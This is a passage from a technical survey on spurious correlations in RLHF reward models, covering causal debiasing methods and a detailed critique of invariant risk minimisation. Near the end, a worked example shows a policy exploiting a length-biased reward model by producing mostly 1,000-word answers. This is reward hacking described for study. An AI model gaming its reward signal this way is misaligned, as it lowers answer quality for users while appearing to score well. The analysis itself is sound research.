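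All of these training sets contain some mixed pairs. If the differences in the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of mixed pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at zero correlation and 14% at 0.9. At 0.9, a set of 15,000 pairs would still have over 2,000 mixed ones, plenty for estimating two weights if the scores were inputs. But the model has to learn to tell the two attributes apart in the text, which is difficult when they rarely conflict. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accordingly describe the result as a statistical problem, not a failure of identification.

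### When labellers write their own queries

Unconfoundedness fails if the same aims shape what people ask and what they prefer. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, people judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in another. Those judging helpfulness mostly asked for assistance, while those judging harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. The data therefore provide little evidence of how someone concerned with harm would judge an ordinary request.

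Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version with synthetic labels for the missing cases, so that they could vary how closely queries matched objectives. Their six training sets had 30,000 pairs each, and the share of pairs in which query type and objective matched ranged from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. They compared three designs:

- The basic model received the labeller's objective as an extra input.
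- The two-headed model learned one representation of the text and had a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to guess the objective from this representation, and training penalised the representation for making the guess easy.

The table gives accuracy on test pairs whose query type did not match the objective.

| Matching share in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
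|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The adversarial design helped most when there were only a few mismatched pairs. With none, it did slightly worse than the basic model on the mismatched test, although it was the most accurate of the three models on matching pairs, at 68.4%. Increasing the number of mismatched pairs from zero to 3,000 raised its accuracy on the mismatched test by 5.4 points. The better architecture made more use of the available overlap but could not make up for a lack of it.

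The experiment was also easier than reality in one respect, because every label came with the labeller's objective. Ordinary preference data rarely include it, so a developer would have to infer it from other information about the user or do without it.

### Collecting data that separate the attributes

Given these results, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend changing how developers collect preference data. Ideally, developers would assign queries and answers at random across a representative group of labellers, which would remove the link between what people ask and what they like. Labellers may still disagree, though, and if half want a brief answer and half want detail, the average preference may suit neither group.

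Developers could also choose the answers deliberately, for example by generating two that differ in only one factor, perhaps by editing one to produce the other. As the global-warming example showed, changing just one attribute of a text is hard, so the quality of these pairs depends on how well a language model can control its output. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest having labellers focus on the pairs for which the model's estimates of the factors are least certain, and asking them to give reasons.

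A labeller's reasons for a choice add information that the choice alone lacks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trained a reward model on comparisons of an agent's behaviour together with explanations such as "avoids collisions". The reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when the distribution shifted. This evidence concerns actions, and written answers may be harder, for instance because a labeller may not realise that length swayed a choice. But if the labeller gives accuracy as the reason, it still points the reward model to the attribute the developer wants.

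### Recovering hidden variables

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, are more hopeful about existing data. They assume that hidden variables Z generate the text T of a query and its answer through an invertible function, T = g(Z), so the text determines every hidden variable. The hidden variables may influence one another. In the first of two settings, they also observe a surrogate S for the spurious attribute, such as the answer's length or the presence of some concept. The hidden variables that depend on S form the spurious group, and the largest set independent of S forms the non-spurious group.

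The aim is to recover the non-spurious group up to an invertible transformation. If the group consists of accuracy and clarity, a method could return their sum and difference, which determine the original two, or any other pair of numbers that preserves the same information. No single output has to correspond to accuracy, so we can't tell from the outputs how much accuracy matters to labellers. The outputs are still enough for training a reward model, since a flexible model can use the information in any of these forms.

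The main condition is that any event involving the spurious variables has a different probability under at least two values of the surrogate S. The proof that the learned representation does not depend on the spurious variables is by contradiction. If it did, some event defined by the representation would involve them, and by the condition the probability of that event would change with S. But the method learns a representation that is independent of S, so every event defined by it has the same probability whatever S is.

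This condition is much stronger than it sounds. Suppose accuracy and clarity are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither is related to a third hidden variable that tracks length. If we plot each answer with accuracy and clarity as its coordinates, then rotate the point around the origin by an angle that depends on length, the cloud of points looks the same at every length, before and after the rotation, because it is round. The rotated coordinates are therefore independent of length, and a model built on them reproduces the data exactly, because it can use length to undo the rotation. Yet changing an answer's length while holding its accuracy and clarity fixed would change both rotated coordinates. Data from this ordinary distribution therefore do not identify the non-spurious group, no matter how many values the surrogate takes.

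Ng and colleagues say that two values of the surrogate are enough. But suppose the length variable is normal with variance 1, and has mean 0 under one value and mean 1 under the other. In both cases it has a 34% probability of lying between 0 and 1, which violates the condition as written. An event like this exists for any two continuous distributions. If the method works in practice, this is probably partly because neural networks tend to learn simpler functions than a rotation that varies with length.

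### Doing without a surrogate

The second setting has several labellers and doesn't require anyone to name a spurious attribute. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables plus noise. One labeller might care about accuracy, clarity and length, and another about accuracy, clarity and emojis. Under the right conditions, the data identify the variables that affect every labeller's reward, here accuracy and clarity, again up to an invertible transformation.

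The labellers must differ enough that their weights span the whole space of hidden variables, which requires at least as many labellers as variables. The theorem also treats each labeller's numerical reward as observed, whereas preference data contain only choices. To equate the shared variables with the non-spurious ones, Ng and colleagues also assume that every labeller uses all the non-spurious variables and that no spurious variable influences every labeller.

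That last assumption excludes the best-known bias, a preference for longer answers. If every labeller somewhat favours longer answers, the method will keep length as a shared variable. It will also remove accuracy if even one labeller never checks facts. The method is therefore better at filtering out idiosyncratic tastes than common human errors.

### From the theorem to a reward model

The practical method, CARD, covers only the setting with a surrogate. It starts by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the text from them. These numbers come in two groups, one free to vary with the surrogate and one meant to be independent of it. The training loss is

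reconstruction error + β × KL(encoding, prior given S) + λ × dependence between the non-spurious group and S.

The second term keeps the encodings close to a learned distribution in which only the spurious group may change with S. The third uses a measure of statistical dependence that also detects non-linear relations. Ng and colleagues found that this term helped when data was limited, although their theory doesn't require it. A small reward model then learns from only the non-spurious group, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

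On synthetic data with a two-valued surrogate, the true and recovered variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Ng and colleagues then tested two spurious correlations in text. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly accompanied correct answers during training. In the other, the model classified shoe reviews after training on positive reviews about colour and negative reviews about size. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy as the test correlation varied.

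| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Ordinary training | 47% | 31% |
| Penalty on dependence | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD is clearly ahead, but on the shoe reviews most of its improvement in worst-case accuracy came with the autoencoder's representation, before any separation of the variables. Worst-case accuracy was 31% with ordinary training, 55% with a reward model trained on both groups of variables, spurious ones included, and 60% with CARD. The separation mattered more for a direct measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 with both groups to 0.15 with the non-spurious group alone.

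### Are the conditions plausible for text?

No function from continuous hidden variables to text can be invertible. A continuous variable has uncountably many values but there are only countably many strings, so some values must produce the same text. Assuming invertibility might still be a tolerable approximation for long answers. It is less convincing for short ones, because one can hardly tell from a one-word answer how clear or complete its author meant it to be.

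The requirement of independence from the surrogate is a more serious difficulty. Complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones, so if length is the surrogate, completeness is spurious by definition and the method is designed to discard it. The same is true of accuracy if careful writers produce longer and more accurate answers. In the shoe reviews, sentiment went together with topic throughout the training data, so if topic is the surrogate, the theorem gives no reason to expect the method to keep any information about sentiment. It therefore doesn't explain why CARD's 60% is better than chance.

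The conditions fit best when something outside the writing process sets the spurious attribute, such as when a developer randomly assigns a greeting or a layout to finished answers. The surrogate is then independent of accuracy. Such data would also have plenty of overlap, and a developer could estimate the greeting's effect without recovering any hidden variables.

### Why both results can be true

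Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take the factors as known and want to predict labels for every combination of them, while Ng and colleagues want to find the factors, and only as a group. Ng and colleagues also use information beyond the query, answers and label, either a surrogate or the identity of each labeller. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several environments may allow weaker ones.

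Accuracy and length always go together in the first 100-pair table, so neither result can separate them there. With length as the surrogate, accuracy counts as spurious. Having many labellers wouldn't help, because that theorem applies only when the hidden variables vary in different directions, and these two never do.

The two approaches give different results on the second table. Its ten mixed pairs are enough to estimate the weights of accuracy and length, provided someone has measured both. But accuracy still correlates strongly with length, so the surrogate theorem would still discard it. Accuracy would be independent of length only if about half of the pairs were mixed. Ng and colleagues' approach therefore needs more variation in the data than Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's, but it doesn't require anyone to name the non-spurious attributes.

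### Splitting the representation without a surrogate

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate causal from spurious factors using ordinary preference data. Their method, CausalRM, splits a language model's representation of each answer into a causal code and a non-causal code, and computes the reward from the causal code alone. A second network is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal code, and training removes from that code the information that makes the prediction possible. Further terms in the training loss limit how much information each code carries and require the two together to reconstruct the original representation.

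The adversarial term pushes everything that predicts the label out of the non-causal code, including spurious attributes. It does not distinguish length from accuracy, so if both predict the preference, it pushes both towards the causal code.

CausalRM was nevertheless more accurate than an ordinary reward model on mathematics problems from data sets outside its training data (85.6% against 83.0%). When Yang and colleagues replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution alone, CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that its scores depend more on correctness than the ordinary model's do.

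They also planted a spurious cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In training pairs where only one answer had the phrase, it was 16 times as likely to be the chosen answer as the rejected one. The best predictor for those data relies on the phrase, however many pairs there are. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both answers, the ordinary model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training without the cue, and CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in a single code without splitting it, lost 4.0 points. Compression thus seems to explain much of the resistance to the cue. It discards information that adds little to the prediction, whether or not that information is spurious.

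Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered up to an invertible transformation, but under conditions that their training doesn't enforce. The proof compares several environments that differ only in their spurious factors, and it requires the causal code to have the same distribution in all of them. It also uses essentially the same richness condition as Ng and colleagues. CausalRM's training data have no environment labels, and its loss doesn't compare environments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering causal mechanisms from purely observational preference data remains an open problem in general.

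## Invariant risk minimisation and where it fails

CausalRM's recovery proof compares several environments that differ only in their spurious factors. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, had earlier compared environments to find the causes of a variable. Their method assumes that environments may differ in many ways, but that none of the differences interferes with the mechanism that produces the target variable. The target then depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, even if the causes themselves become more or less common.

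### Testing for stable prediction

Their method tests, for every subset of the candidate variables, whether the target depends on that subset in the same way in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the variables that all the remaining subsets share. One version of the test fits a single linear regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

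In the earlier example of 200 answers, care affected the rating and length did not. Suppose that in a second environment only 20% of writers are careful, and an editor decides by coin toss whether each answer is long or short. The table gives the share of good ratings.

| Conditioning on | First environment | Second environment | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 42% | No |
| Length | Long 78%, short 42% | Long 42%, short 42% | No |
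| Care | Careful 90%, careless 30% | Careful 90%, careless 30% | Yes |
| Care and length | Careful 90%, careless 30% at either length | Careful 90%, careless 30% at either length | Yes |

Two subsets survive, and care is the only variable in both, so the method returns care.

With finite samples, the tests can make mistakes. If each test rejects a truly invariant subset with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every variable the method returns is a true cause. This holds because the method returns only the variables common to all subsets that are not rejected. If the set of true causes is not rejected, every returned variable must belong to it. The guarantee therefore depends only on the test of that set, however many other tests the method runs.

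The guarantee is easy to meet partly because the method can return no causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the method returns no causes. The same would happen above if half of the writers in the second environment were careful, because the overall share of good ratings would then be 60% in both. Better environments let the method find more causes. Researchers don't have to know what changed between environments, and they can create them by splitting one data set, provided they split on a variable that the target does not influence.

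This approach suits a table with a few meaningful columns. Twenty candidate variables have more than a million subsets. The pixels of an image or the words of an answer are also not plausible causes. The basic version requires the target's noise to have the same distribution in every environment.

### Learning a representation instead

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues adapted the idea to inputs such as images in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They imagine training a network to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the network learns to classify the landscape and then fails on a cow at the beach. If grass appears behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another, the difference is a sign that the correlation is unstable. Pooling and shuffling the pictures from both countries destroys that information.

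IRM looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns the input into features, and a classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

subject to: in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

A representation that includes the landscape violates the constraint because the best weight for grass differs between the two countries. For squared error and the usual classification loss, the constraint means that the average label, given the features, must be the same in every environment where those features occur. The amount of noise around that average may vary, which the basic version of invariant causal prediction does not allow.

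The problem has two levels, since checking the constraint for any one Φ means solving a separate minimisation in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1. In it, Φ outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier shrinks to a single number w that multiplies the prediction and always equals 1:

minimise the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)².

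This dummy classifier stays fixed during training. It tests whether scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. If it would, the slope is not zero and the objective penalises the predictor. The constant λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

### Two noise levels

Their first example has a cause X1 and an effect X2 of the target Y:

X1 = noise with variance σ²

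Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table shows the least-squares coefficients for each environment and for the two pooled in equal parts.

| Regression | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 alone | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.968 |
| Both: weight on X1 | 0.091 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
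| Both: weight on X2 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.938 |

The coefficient is the same in every environment only when X1 is the sole predictor. With both variables, the weights are 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1), which change with the noise, and the pooled weights also depend on the mix of environments.

Using X2 nevertheless greatly reduces the error that ERM minimises. The pooled regression on both variables has a mean squared error of about 0.9 in either environment, while prediction from the cause alone has an error of 10 in one and 20 in the other. But if someone intervenes to set X2 to 1,000, the pooled regression is off by more than 900, while the causal predictor does exactly as well as before.

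We can check by hand that the dummy classifier identifies the right predictor here. For a prediction aX1 + bX2, the slope at w = 1 is zero when

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

With a single environment, the equation has a curve of solutions. For it to hold at both 10 and 20, the bracket and b² must each be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The solution a = 0 always predicts zero and has twice the error of a = 1, so minimising error selects a = 1, the causal predictor.

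However, this argument treats the penalty as an absolute constraint. The pooled regression violates it only slightly, with a total penalty of 0.69 before multiplication by λ. Its total error is 1.9, compared with 30 for the causal predictor, so it scores better on the practical objective until λ exceeds about 41. A developer who did not know the answer would have no obvious reason to set λ that high.

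### What the linear theorem requires

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a general result for linear models. The target is a weighted sum of hidden causal variables plus independent noise, and the input is a linear mixture of those variables and others, from which the causal ones are recoverable. Let d be the number of input dimensions, and r the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. If the representation supports an invariant predictor in more than

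d − r + d/r

sufficiently varied training environments, that predictor is invariant in all environments. "Sufficiently varied" has a technical definition, linear general position, under which each new environment has to rule out some solutions that the others allow. Two random halves of the same data set don't qualify, because their distributions are identical.

For an input of 10 dimensions and a representation that keeps 5, the theorem requires more than 7 environments. For 768 dimensions, a common size for a language model's summary of a text, and a representation that keeps 100, it requires at least 676. The bound can be higher than necessary. In the example above, it requires more than three environments, but two were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for non-linear representations.

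### Colored MNIST

Their best-known experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and 5 to 9 the other, and the experimenters then flip a quarter of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognises every digit is only 75% accurate. They colour each image red or green. The colour agrees with the final label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

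Colour is the better predictor in training and a terrible one in the test. The table gives the accuracies.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRM ignored most of the colour information, even though the experimenters hadn't specified that colour was the problem. But according to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), the experimenters tried random settings for IRM and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. They chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. The experiment therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a nearly invariant predictor, but not whether a developer could recognise the right settings from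 training data alone.

### More spurious features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times some mean, plus normally distributed noise. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that changes. Even with unlimited data, linear IRM is guaranteed to find the best invariant predictor only if there are more environments than environmental features.

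Two environmental features are enough to see why. Suppose all noise has variance 1, and the features have these means:

| Environment | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each feature changes between A and B, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both, so a representation containing the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. Suppose there is also one invariant feature, with mean 1, which alone gives 84% accuracy in every environment. The sum alone gives 98% accuracy in training and 2% in the test. IRM minimises the training loss among the predictors that satisfy its constraint, so it uses both the invariant feature and the sum, which gives 99% accuracy in training and 7% in the test.

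A third training environment in which both means were 1 would solve the problem. The sum would have a mean of 2 there, and no other combination of the two features would be stable across all three environments. In general, each environment adds an equation that a stable combination must satisfy. Barring coincidences among the means, such a combination exists as long as there are no more equations than environmental features.

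The requirement is milder than the original theorem's, which grows with the size of the whole input, but it is still hard to meet if spurious attributes are as numerous as Srivastava and colleagues assume. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the original theorem doesn't establish how many directions IRM's representation will keep, so a developer can't tell in advance whether the condition holds.

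Their result for non-linear representations is more damaging but harder to interpret. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, it can match the best invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training examples, so its penalty is tiny. In a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time, apart from an error term that shrinks as the test environment gets farther from the training ones.

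This proves that a very small penalty does not guarantee invariance in new environments. It doesn't prove that training would find such an odd predictor, which has to apply different rules to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fundamentally fails to improve on ERM in this setting. That is fair as a claim about guarantees, but their own linear theorem describes cases in which IRM works.

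### A penalty that accepts the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding more environments of the same kind would not fix. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, X1 for the digit and X2 for the colour, and predict a label of +1 or −1. X1 matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. X2 matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table shows each method's output for two inputs, and its loss (half the mean squared error).

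| Method | Output when both bits are +1 | Output when X1 = +1, X2 = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, dummy classifier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRM does not use the colour under the original constraint, but with the dummy classifier it relies on the colour even more than ERM does, although its penalty is exactly zero.

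This happens because the dummy classifier tests only whether scaling all the outputs together would help, whereas the original constraint requires each output to have the same meaning in every environment. When the digit and colour disagree, the last predictor outputs 0.29 in the direction of the digit. The digit is right in 69% of such cases in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 99% in the test environment. These differences should disqualify the predictor, but the scaling test averages over all inputs, so errors at the other outputs cancel them.

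Adding training environments does not solve the problem, because the slope depends linearly on how often the colour agrees with the label. A predictor whose slope is zero at two rates of agreement therefore has zero slope at every rate. More data can only change which of the acceptable predictors has the lowest loss, and the correct one has the lowest loss only if the colour is nearly useless on average across the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had asked whether a non-invariant predictor could score well on both the penalty and the loss, and this example shows that it can.

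The example concerns confidence more than accuracy. All three predictors follow the digit whenever the bits disagree, so they are all 90% accurate in the test. In experiments with neural networks, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM on the original Colored MNIST, and about the same loss as ERM on the version built to make IRMv1 fail. IRMv1's predicted disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed shape and colour separately.

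Exact invariance is also fragile with finite samples. In one set of three environments, a version of IRM with a strict constraint finds the correct predictor. Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement rates in these environments by at most half a percentage point, roughly what random sampling might do. The only predictor that still satisfied the constraint was one that outputs zero for every input. A moderate λ allows for such noise, but it also lets through some real violations of invariance, and there is no established principle for choosing λ.

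### Comparison with a well-tuned baseline

These results left open the possibility that IRM works better in practice than in theory. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's four original authors, tested this on image classification in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven data sets, holding out each environment in turn and giving every method the same search over settings.

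ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0% when settings were chosen using only held-out data from the training environments. Most of that gap comes from one data set, DomainNet, where ERM led by 5.5 points. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

The Colored MNIST results show how much the choice of settings matters. They average over all three choices of held-out environment, so they are not comparable with the original test accuracies.

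| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a clear advantage only when the experimenter can use data from the test environment to choose its settings. Usually, only validation data from the training environments are available. Models that use colour score higher on these data, so choosing settings this way favours the ones that fail in the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for generalising to new environments is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

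### Replies and later variants

One reply is that IRM had little to remove in most of those data sets. Their environments differ mainly in image style, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, the environment probably carries no information about how images map to labels. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ERM to do well in such cases. When people label images by looking at them, the relation from image to label is often stable, and ERM can learn it given enough data and a flexible enough model. IRM should be more useful where a misleading feature's relation to the label changes between environments.

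Kamath and colleagues also prove a result in IRM's favour. If the inputs and labels have finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly in a certain sense, then almost any two distinct environments are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant under the original constraint. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so a grouping is very unlikely to look stable by accident. Rosenfeld and colleagues require more environments than environmental features because their features are continuous. Continuous features have infinitely many weighted combinations, and when environments are scarce, there is always one that happens to be stable, like the sum above.

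Later work has modified many parts of the method. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) replaces the two-level optimisation with a game between environments, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) is an attempt to extend the guarantees beyond linear models. Other variants penalise differences in average loss between environments or limit how much information the representation carries. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results also cover several of the alternatives available in 2020, including the penalty on differences in loss. More recently, *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the ideas behind IRM to unlabelled data.

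Other researchers keep ERM and change the data. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, assume that networks learn spurious features faster than the features that matter. They train one network to exaggerate whatever it learns first, and a second to learn what the first one missed. They then choose which examples to keep based on how difficult each one is for the two networks. On Waterbirds, a data set of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, ordinary training on a selected 10% of the images raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by about 11%. The method needs no environment labels, but it would select the wrong examples if the spurious feature were harder to learn.

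### Text classification in 2026

Earlier tests of IRM on language gave mixed results. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 test in which models predicted whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when the experimenters built environments that differed in a known bias.

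In their own study, they build the environments deliberately. The three tasks are to classify whether readers found a book review helpful, what topic a news article covers, and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance. For each task, they create a misleading shortcut in three ways: inserting a word determined by the label throughout the text, inserting a word influenced by a hidden confounder that also influences the label, and selecting examples so that an existing feature correlates with the label. The shortcut's correlation with the label differs in strength between the two training environments and reverses in the test. The table gives test accuracy with ERM, then IRM.

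| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines a word | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden confounder | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine cases. On data that resembled the training set, IRM was worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because the shortcut still worked there.

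In two of the experiments, the selected feature was text length. In the film-genre experiment, most of the training examples were long romances or short thrillers, and the test set contained only short romances and long thrillers. ERM's accuracy fell to 20.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while IRM reached 70.1%. This experiment is the closest of the set to length bias in reward models, and it shows that IRM can remove reliance on length when the link between length and label differs clearly between environments.

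The evidence is weaker for confounding. Grunenwald and colleagues compared four values of λ and state that every one consistently outperformed ERM, but their detailed results for confounding show ERM was more accurate than all four versions of IRM in each of the 12 combinations of task and label noise. The comparison of λ values averaged over different strengths of the shortcut, which may explain the conflict with the main results, but the gains in the middle row of the table look less secure than the others.

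They also chose λ by accuracy under the reversed shortcut, the practice Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned about. The best value was 100 in the main experiments and 1,000 in a test on biographies. The biography task was to tell two professions apart when gender predicted the profession in training but the association was reversed at test time. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. The correlation came from real biographies, though they resampled them to set its strength in each environment.

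A test with actors' names shows what happens when the penalty is too strong. In the training data, Morgan Freeman's name appeared mostly in positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. With ERM, inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points on average. IRM with λ = 100 reduced this drop to 4.9 points, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. The 4.9-point average combines a 14.8-point drop on negative reviews with a 5.1-point gain on positive ones, so the classifier had partly reversed its response to the names instead of ignoring them. With λ = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly better than ERM's, but the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points.

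All of these classifiers were linear. A language model, DistilBERT, converted each text into 768 numbers, and training adjusted only the weights on those numbers. The experiments introduced one main shortcut at a time and varied it across two environments, a setup close to the favourable case in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem. The experiments did not test whether IRM would work as well if training could change the whole language model, or if many unknown shortcuts varied at once.

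The label proportions also stayed fixed. When they change between environments, IRM can fail even without a shortcut. Suppose a word appears in 60% of thrillers and 20% of romances in every environment. Where the two genres are equally common, a description containing the word has a 75% chance of being a thriller. Where only one description in ten is a thriller, the chance is 25%. No single prediction from the word is optimal in both environments, even though its frequency within each genre is the same, so IRM's constraint would discard useful evidence.

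## What counts as an environment in preference data

Before applying IRM to a reward model, a developer has to divide the preference data into environments. In a useful division, the correlation between spurious attributes and the labels differs in strength across environments, but the relation between causal attributes and reward stays the same. Developers often know which model wrote an answer, who labelled it or which data set it came from, and any of these could define the environments.

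### From stability to invariance

IRM can succeed only if some representation Φ* of the input satisfies IRM's constraint in every environment, including new ones. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) call this the invariance condition in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. The condition's terms correspond closely to those of the causal graph behind Crome.

| IRM | Preference data |
|---|---|
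| Input X | The query and both answers |
| Label Y | The labeller's choice, L |
| Invariant representation Φ*(X) | The query and the causal attributes of both answers |
| Environment | One combination of generator and labellers |
| Invariance condition | Stability assumption |

The last row is only approximate, because stability concerns the true reward, whereas IRM compares labels. Suppose one answer is better by 1.39 points, so careful labellers choose it 80% of the time. A second group has the same standards but clicks at random on one pair in five, so it chooses that answer 74% of the time. The average label differs between the groups, so IRM's constraint would reject even a representation with exactly the right attributes.

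Like IRM, Crome is meant to produce a predictor that depends only on stable attributes. However, its training uses no environment labels, and its loss has no term that compares environments. Where IRM would use differences between environments as evidence, Srivastava and colleagues rely on their oracle's judgement of which attributes are causal.

### Labellers who want different things

The stability assumption explicitly allows for a change of labeller, but labellers are a questionable choice of environment if they want different things, because the relation between attributes and reward then changes too. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) traces such changes to culture, expertise, the demands of the task and long use of a system, and adds that new labellers may have preferences absent from the training data.

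Suppose experts choose the more detailed of two answers 80% of the time and beginners choose it 30% of the time. Detail matters to both groups, but no single prediction based on it is optimal for both, so IRM would discard it. If the groups are equally large, ERM predicts 55%, which matches neither group.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, try to avoid this averaging by training several reward models together, along with a network that sets each model's weight for a given input. Their tests used simulated robots, so it's unclear how well the method would work on text.

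Another solution is to include what the person wants in the query. *RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,097 cases, each with four answers in different styles. Each answer comes with three equivalent prompts that make its style the preferred one. Ordinary queries rarely indicate which style the user wants, but these prompts do, so the relation from query and answer to reward is stable even though style affects the reward.

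As with Ng and colleagues' method for several labellers, comparing groups also cannot reveal a bias that all of them share.

### Generators, including the policy

A new generator may write longer answers or make more mistakes, but this doesn't change what labellers want. Generators are therefore the best candidates for environments, as long as similar people judge the answers from each one.

Training a policy against a reward model also creates a new generator. Suppose a reward model has learned to give one point per 100 words because 300-word answers in its training data were usually better than 100-word ones. The table shows how the optimal policy with β = 1 changes the answers to one query.

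| Length | Share before | Share after | Good answers at this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 80% | 8% | 50% |
| 300 words | 19.9% | 14% | 80% |
| 1,000 words | 0.1% | 78% | 10% |

Overall, the share of good answers falls from 56% to 23% after the optimisation. Longer answers, which used to be better on average, are now worse, although an answer of a given length is as likely to be good as before. Only one answer in a thousand was 1,000 words long before the optimisation, so the preference data would have contained little evidence of this reversal.

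Unlike a new country or a new hospital, this environment depends on the reward model's own errors. A developer cannot collect data from it in advance, but can label some of the policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them.

### Data sets and kinds of query

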